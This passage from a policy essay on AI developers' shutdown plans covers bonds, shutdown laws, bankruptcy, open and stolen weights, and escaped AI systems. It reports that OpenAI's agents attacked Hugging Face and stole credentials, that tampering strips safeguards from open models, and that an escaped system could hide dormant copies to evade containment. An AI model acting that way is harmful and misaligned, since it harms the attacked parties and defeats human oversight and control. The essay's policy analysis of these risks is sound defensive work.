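O'Brien and colleagues thought that developers might need outside support to manage shutdowns responsibly. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a forum post, by contrast urges one company to stop regardless of what its rivals do. It argues that at least three companies have said they might prefer to slow down but expect the others to race ahead, so a company that stopped would show that coordination is possible. The post concedes that the others would probably not follow. A plan that relies on one company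 stopping alone is therefore not very dependable.

Mengesha offers some evidence that uncertainty makes matters worse. In experiments modeled on climate change, players had to jointly contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it. If developers published if-then plans, each would know what its rivals intend to do, which could reduce some of this uncertainty, but the plans would not force rivals to follow through.

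One way to make a promise more credible is a bond, which Mengesha includes in the registry. A developer would deposit money and lose it if it failed to act after its declared trigger. If stopping costs $c$, the bond is $B$, and outsiders would notice a broken promise with probability $q$, the bond gives the developer a financial reason to stop when:

$$q \times B > c$$

With a cost of $120 million and an even chance of discovery, the bond must exceed $240 million.

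Many small companies could not afford a bond of this size, but the bond could vary with a developer's earnings. A developer that earns $1 million a day loses only $3 million by stopping for three days, so it needs a bond of $6 million. However, its model may cause just as much harm as a larger developer's.

A more serious objection is that developers could game the triggers. A developer that loses its bond only when its own trigger goes off has a reason to set the trigger high, or to avoid checking closely whether it has been reached. Mehta considers gaming the most important structural weakness of bank-style rules for AI. Banks lowered their risk-weighted assets by choosing favorable assumptions for their own models, and regulators responded with a floor of 72.5 percent of the figure from a standard method. The equivalent for AI would be minimum triggers that no developer could weaken, with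 outside auditors to check the measurements.

Outsiders could also decide when a trigger has been met. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Anthropic committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees, and OpenAI followed. Evaluators inside the company would be more likely to notice a broken promise. If they raised the chance of discovery from 50 to 90 percent, a bond of about $133 million would be as effective as one of $240 million. But access does not give evaluators authority, and those who depend on a company's invitation may hesitate to call for a stop that costs it $120 million.

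A law can bind every developer at once, which weakens a developer's excuse that its rivals would carry on if it stopped. The Kill Switch bill would let the government order a shutdown and fine a developer up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed. Over three days that is $60 million, half of what the hypothetical developer loses by obeying, so the fine alone would not persuade it. The government could also go to court. Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes model legislation that would make frontier developers pay for any catastrophic harm their AI models cause, even if a model acted in a way nobody expected. That would give a developer a strong reason to stop early, though harm beyond what it could pay for would not strengthen that reason.

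Officials can abuse the power to stop a model. Mehta warns that they might use a safety system to retaliate against a company or force it to build in backdoors, and recommends court review and laws that expire unless Congress renews them. The two American proposals protect developers to different degrees. Under the Kill Switch bill, a developer has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If officials do not answer within five days, the request fails and the developer can only go to court. Under the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an emergency order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it, which requires substantial evidence of severe harm.

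The blueprint's approach seems better. Nearly all of the invented case fits within seventy-two hours, and officials facing a real emergency should be able to show a judge some evidence by then. The blueprint would also let officials act when severe harm is imminent, as banking authorities can when a bank is about to fail, while the Kill Switch bill requires that an incident has already occurred. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so a developer might argue that an attack like the one on Hugging Face did not count.

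Both proposals try to spare small firms. The bill covers developers with at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI, which would exempt a well-funded laboratory that has not sold anything yet. The blueprint's threshold combines computing power with at least $100 million of spending on training in the past year, measures more closely related to the danger.

### When the company fails but the model works

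Running out of money is different from a safety failure. Character.AI, a service on which people create and chat with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) shows that it sought to sell substantially all its assets free of existing claims. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, with a bid of over $32 million. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain other assets.

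According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the court will consider the sales on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete them around December 31, 80 days after the filing. The aim throughout has been to keep the service running. After a safety failure, by contrast, the developer may have plenty of money, and keeping the model running is the danger. Finding a buyer to carry on the business, as a bankruptcy court usually tries to do, would not help.

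The California Attorney General's Office announced that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million held by minors (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). Constantin reports that some users had discussed self-harm and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" characters, and that the company had stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money (*Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, 2026). The states argued that the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honor requests to delete data.

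Character.AI replied that it was not selling the data to a data buyer. It said the information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts and chat histories, and that accounts of users under 18 would not move. That answers the objection about children but does not cover the roughly 19 million adult accounts in the United States. Those users would benefit from keeping their accounts and histories, but it is still unclear what else the new owner may do with their conversations.

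If a frontier developer went bankrupt, its weights could be sold. Its safety framework, like a privacy policy, is largely the company's own promise and might not bind the buyer. The highest bidder might also be unable to keep the weights secure. A living will should therefore have a separate chapter on insolvency that says who may buy the weights, who guards them until the sale and how the company will pay the guards.

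The two kinds of failure can also happen at the same time. If a model causes great harm, lawsuits could bankrupt the developer while it is still searching for copies of the model or helping victims. Creditors could then claim the money it had reserved for the response, unless it had placed that money in a trust they could not claim from.

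## Which failures can no recovery plan undo?

A bank can reopen after a bail-in, and a developer can often repair a model and put it back into service. But some failures cannot be undone. Shutting down the developer's copy of a dangerous model will not retrieve the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded, or undo a killing the model has already helped someone commit.

### What a bank's plan can rely on

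Most of a bank's losses are financial, so an authority can move them from one group of people to another, as it does in a bail-in. A court can also shift the financial cost of an injury by making an AI developer pay the victim, but the victim is still injured.

An authority can also more or less freeze a bank over a weekend, when markets are closed and customers can move little money. AI agents work through weekends, and the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers happened on a Saturday. A developer can freeze the models on its own computers, but it has no control over copies on anyone else's.

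A central bank can create money and lend it to a bank that runs out of cash. Mehta sees no equivalent remedy once a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) has spread. So more depends on what the developer and the authorities did beforehand.

Mehta lists three more differences. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its equity, which gives auditors a way to look for hidden losses, but no such identity holds for a model's capabilities. A bank's lenders and trading partners constantly reprice its risk, as Credit Suisse found, but AI developers face no similar pressure. AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years, so AI supervisors have less time to form a judgment.

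One objection, given these gaps, is that bank-style ratios and buffers would look rigorous but give false assurance. Mehta raises this objection and answers that the proposal copies the function of bank rules rather than their form, and that exercises would test the measurements. This is a fair answer for anything an exercise can reproduce, such as the time it takes to warn other developers, but no amount of practice would enable a developer to recover weights that outsiders already have.

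### Publishing the weights

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights. A developer that does this permanently loses the ability to monitor users, block them, or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their work on deployment corrections because they thought the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Most of the living will proposed earlier, including the shutdown options and the tests for resuming service, would have no effect on a published model.

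A safeguard could survive publication if the developer built it into the weights so firmly that nobody could remove it. Researchers have proposed dozens of such defenses. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defenses, against nine kinds of tampering. Each model complied with harmful requests after at least one kind of tampering, while keeping most of its general ability.

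These defenses also tend to do worse in outside tests than their developers claim. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on new defenses often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile retraining, while the best defenses withstood several hundred in tests by outsiders. The main TamperBench tests used fairly small models, and better defenses may emerge. For now, though, a developer should assume that users can remove any safeguards it publishes.

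### The economics of irreversible choices

Publishing model weights, unlike having them stolen, is a developer's choice. Economists studied irreversible choices like this in the 1970s, mostly in connection with land. The main works are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. The government could keep the forest and still build the road later, but it could not get the old forest back after building the road.

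Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not mind taking risks. To see why, suppose a developer earns 10 in each of two periods while its model is in use. The model has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and a harmful model causes damage of 100 in the second period if people can still use it. The developer knows whether the model is harmful by the start of that period.

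| Choice | Result if the model is safe (80 percent) | Result if it is harmful (20 percent) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it now, with the ability to withdraw it | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Release it now, with no way back | 20 | −80 | 0 |
| Wait one period, then release it only if it is safe | 10 | 0 | 8 |

The ability to withdraw the model is worth 10, because the developer can get 18 with it and at most 8 without it.

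A planner who works only with averages would overlook the value of waiting. In the second period, a model in use brings a gain of 10 with a probability of 80 percent and a net loss of 90 with a probability of 20 percent, which averages to a loss of 10. The planner would therefore put the value of holding the model back at 0, the same as publishing it now, and might as well toss a coin. This ignores the fact that the developer will know more by then. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the missing amount, which for a second-period result of $R$ is:

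$$\text{option value} = E[\max(R, 0)] - \max(E[R], 0) = 8 - 0 = 8$$

Here $E$ is the average over all outcomes. The OECD describes this quantity, also called quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It is never negative, because a developer can always ignore what it learns.

Waiting can still be the wrong choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher claimed only that lost flexibility should count against an irreversible action, not that people should avoid all such actions. If $p$ is the chance that the model is harmful, publishing it at once is worth $20 - 100p$ and waiting is worth $10(1 - p)$. Publishing is better when $p$ is below one in nine, about 11 percent.

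The early proofs covered simple cases, such as all-or-nothing decisions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognized, but that it fails if people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. Publishing weights is close to an all-or-nothing decision, so the early proofs apply to it fairly well.

### Learning by releasing

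The example assumes that the developer can find out whether the model is harmful without releasing it. Fisher and Hanemann call this "independent learning". Biologists, for instance, can study the plants in a forest without cutting it down. But an oil company may have to drill to learn whether there is any oil. The argument for going ahead with some development is stronger in such cases of "dependent learning".

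AI developers learn in both ways. They can test for many dangers before release, but OpenAI found out how sycophantic its GPT-4o update was only after people had begun using it. It therefore matters how widely a developer has to release a model to learn whether it is harmful. Suppose the developer offers the model to a tenth of its customers in the first period, on its own computers, and this reveals any harm. The trial earns 1, and a full release in the second period if the model is safe earns an average of 8. The total of 9 is slightly better than waiting.

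The result is very different if the developer gives those customers the weights. Any of them can pass on the file, so a harmful model could still do its full damage:

$$1 + 0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100 = -11$$

A small trial is a good way to learn only if the developer can end it.

Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024) also show, in *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature*, that when an investor learns faster by investing more, the best strategy under some conditions is to invest gradually.

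*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting, and that cannot scale it back down. The company may know more than its regulator, and it may gain more than society does from success or lose less from failure. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale by each date based on what the regulator has learned by then. The company can go more slowly if it discovers something worrying. Among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would always still want to enforce later.

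For AI, such a limit might let a developer use a model internally, then offer it to customers on its own computers, and publish the weights last. But the proof assumes that the company never profits from an outcome that harms society, and a developer might well profit from a harmful model for a time.

### How much the tests might miss

Waiting is worth 8 only if the developer's tests never miss a harmful model. If they miss a share $m$ of harmful models, the developer will publish some of those too, and the value of waiting falls to:

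$$8 - 18m$$

If the tests miss 50 percent of harmful models, the value is −1, so the developer would do better never to publish. Waiting and then publishing is worthwhile only if the tests catch at least 56 percent of harmful models.

Developers' frameworks have said little about this number. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* reviews five frameworks as they stood in early 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published the review, but Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it and give their own views. They argue that the companies did not adequately account for dangers their tests might miss, and did not estimate the total risk or the risk left after all safeguards. The companies also treated a model's test results as the limit of its abilities, although users may later find ways to make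 it do more. Mature industries, by contrast, assume that they have probably missed something important.

The reviewers think superintelligent AI would most likely lead to disaster, but their criticism does not depend on this. In the example, a developer that does not know its miss rate cannot tell whether publishing after a clean test is worth 8 or −1. Several companies have revised their frameworks since the review, so some details are out of date. Dangers nobody has thought of are also hard to quantify. Collman and colleagues reply that even a guess is useful if others can see and criticize it.

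### The case for publishing anyway

Open models have benefits. AISI notes that users can run them privately, adapt them and build on them without worrying that the provider will change or retire them, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. They can also be cheaper. A long simulated cyberattack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026. An open model is also a good fallback because it can't be recalled. A hospital with its own copy will still have it after the developer shuts down everything else.

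GLM-5.2 was also the open model that Hugging Face used during the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, also quoted there, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot adapt that fast. Hugging Face is a company of AI specialists, so its experience is probably a poor guide to how hospitals would fare.

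Supporters of open release also argue that a model adds little risk if people can already get something equally capable. In the example, if 90 of the 100 units of damage would happen anyway with other models, publishing adds only 10. The value of publishing is then 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 18, the same as for a release that the developer can withdraw.

It is hard to decide what to compare the new model with. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. But OpenAI can monitor and block the users of GPT-5.2, and nobody can do that with a downloaded model. GLM-5.2 was also willing to help develop cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models in the comparison. For a malicious user, the relevant comparison is with earlier open models, and CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable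 of those at its release. The argument that a release adds little risk is therefore weakest for the most capable open model, and much stronger for the fifth or sixth to reach the same level.

Another reply is that published models soon become outdated. *Open-weight models*, a collection of reports by the research organization Epoch AI, puts the best open models an average of four months behind the best closed ones. So defenders who can use the newest closed models may have better tools than attackers with old open ones. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

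But a published model can also improve. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Anyone else with the money and skill could retrain published weights too. Powerful models also get easier to run. Epoch AI found that models that fit on consumer hardware match frontier performance within about a year. Whether a model becomes safer with age depends on the danger. A software attack stops working once everyone has fixed the weakness, but instructions for making a pathogen stay useful for as long as people lack immunity or treatment.

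### Stolen weights

A thief often has a reason to keep the weights private, since a secret tool is worth more to a spy agency or criminal gang than one everybody has. At first there may be only a few copies. If the police find the computers running them, or a cloud provider cuts off the account, the theft may do limited damage. But the developer can never be sure it has found every copy, because one could be stored on a forgotten hard drive.

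Hugging Face could make the credentials that OpenAI's agents stole from it useless by replacing them. A developer cannot do this with stolen weights, because training a new model does not stop the old one from working. The thief can also study the weights to find ways around the safeguards on the version that customers still use.

A developer that notices the theft can still warn governments and strengthen its own safeguards. It can also give defenders early access to the stolen model, so they can look for the weaknesses an attacker would use it to find.

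O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to be careful with partners that hold weights, and simple arithmetic supports them. If a developer and three partners each have a 2 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them does is:

$$1 - 0.98^{4} \approx 0.08$$

Each additional partner adds nearly 2 percentage points, however well the developer guards its own copy.

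### Harm that has already happened

Some harm continues after the model that contributed to it is withdrawn. Suppose someone uses a model to help release a pathogen that infects 10 people, and the number of infections doubles every five days. After 30 days there will be 640 infections, whether the developer withdrew the model on the first day or the last. Withdrawal might prevent a second attack, but doctors and health officials would have to stop the outbreak. The developer can help them by keeping records of the model's responses to the attacker.

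A company can change a disclosed password in minutes, but it cannot replace a patient's medical history. If OpenAI's agent had seen patient records in the Medicare breach, repairing the portal would not have made the records private again.

Bank failures also do irreversible damage. People who lost their jobs or homes after 2008 lost years that a resolution plan would not have given back. Such a plan can limit the damage by keeping payments and lending going. An AI developer's plan is no worse in this respect, because it too can prevent only harm that has not happened yet.

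The difference is partly one of scale. Collman and colleagues point out that a failed bridge or a car crash can kill only so many people, so society could accept trial and error as a way to improve safety. They put the upper limit for frontier AI at the extinction of all life on Earth. The likelihood of that is disputed, but even a much smaller disaster, such as a pandemic, would be too harmful a way to find out what a plan had missed.

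### A system beyond anyone's control

The most extreme case is an AI system that nobody can switch off. Gruetzemacher uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher treats the extremely costly cases and the impossible ones as separate problems.

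If regaining control would be extremely costly, the authorities can still use the escalating measures described earlier, which end with cutting off electricity. Gruetzemacher suggests setting the threshold for each measure at roughly the damage it would do. If cutting off a region's networks would cost $50 billion, officials should do it only to prevent harm on that scale.

Containment can itself cause irreversible harm. Gruetzemacher warns that disrupting computer networks for several days could cause a supply-chain catastrophe. Containment may also be hard to end, because a hostile system could hide dormant copies and restart when the restrictions ease. The surest remedy would be to keep some restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the affected computers and networks, but Gruetzemacher thinks neither is likely unless the damage has already come close to threatening humanity's survival.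 Containment is easiest soon after a capable system escapes, while it still depends on a few identifiable computers.

A response plan is useless if control is impossible to regain. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends resilience, meaning changes made in advance so that regaining control would be extremely costly rather than impossible. For example, robots could have hardware that requires regular authorization from a system people control. Power plants could keep a physical shutdown that no hacker can bypass, and require two people to restart them.

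The distinction helps with planning, but officials may not know during an incident which situation they are in. They would presumably have to act as if they could still win. The examples of resilience also assume that systems that are secure today would resist a superintelligent attacker. Gruetzemacher admits that experts would need to compile a much longer list and that no obvious organization exists to do this. He also admits that the paper does not address coordination between countries, which is a large omission because the copies would probably cross borders.

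### Preparing before dangerous capabilities spread

Resilience also helps against published and stolen models. A hospital needs the same defenses whether an attacker downloaded a model legally, stole it or bought it from the thief. AISI describes the lag between closed models and open ones as time for defenders to prepare.

That time seems to be short. AISI found that the cyber abilities of two leading open models in 2026 matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions but only four to six on tests with public ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, so the private tests are probably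 the better guide to general ability. AISI cautions that its estimate of four to seven months does not predict when open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

The arithmetic is much the same as for a recovery indicator. A hospital network that needs one month to decide and eight to replace its vulnerable systems needs nine months' warning. It finishes with a month to spare if the lag is ten months, but is exposed for four months if the lag is five.

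Some defenses need to become much faster. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 per release. Software makers often publish a fix before they deliver it, and a capable open model makes that gap more dangerous. Closing the gap would protect users no matter which model an attacker has.

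Slower scaling would give defenders more time. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to cases in which society gradually learns to reduce a technology's harm, for example through safety research or new laws, and find that the adaptive speed limit is still the best policy. Gruetzemacher argues that resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development. That may be true, but governments can still neglect it. Gruetzemacher notes that none has acted on existing research into how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

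### Duties that must come first

A developer's plan can leave some tasks until after a failure, such as repairing a hosted model. Others have to be complete beforehand, because afterwards there is little left to do:

| Irreversible event | What must be ready beforehand | What can still help afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | A trial on the developer's own computers; attempts to strip the safeguards; an estimate of what the tests miss; outside review | Warnings and tools for defenders |
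| Theft of weights | Strong security; a list of every copy; as few partners with copies as possible | A search for the copies; early access for defenders |
| Death, disease or lost secrets | Limits on dangerous uses; activity records; money for victims | Tracing, treatment and compensation |
| Loss of control | Isolated tests; physical shutdowns; supplies to get people through a shutdown | Containment, if anyone can still regain control |

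The duties concerning theft and loss of control have to apply before a model is released. Weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that an unreleased model can do harm. A developer therefore needs security and isolation in place before it trains or tests a dangerous model.

A company must also save for a pause in advance, because without the money it will have a strong reason to decide that it doesn't need to pause. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic's original framework committed the company to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, and that Anthropic later removed this commitment. No other framework they reviewed had one.

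Outside review should come earliest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. A banking authority can wait until a bank is about to fail and then take control of it, but no authority can take control of a published model. Current American policy has the order of review backwards. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, which their developers can still withdraw if a reviewer wrongly passes them. The Next Web reports that the framework does not so far cover open models.

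Review would also delay safe models. In the example, four of five models are safe, and holding one back for a period costs 10. A developer can avoid most of that cost by offering the model on its own computers during the review, though people who need to run it privately would still have to wait.
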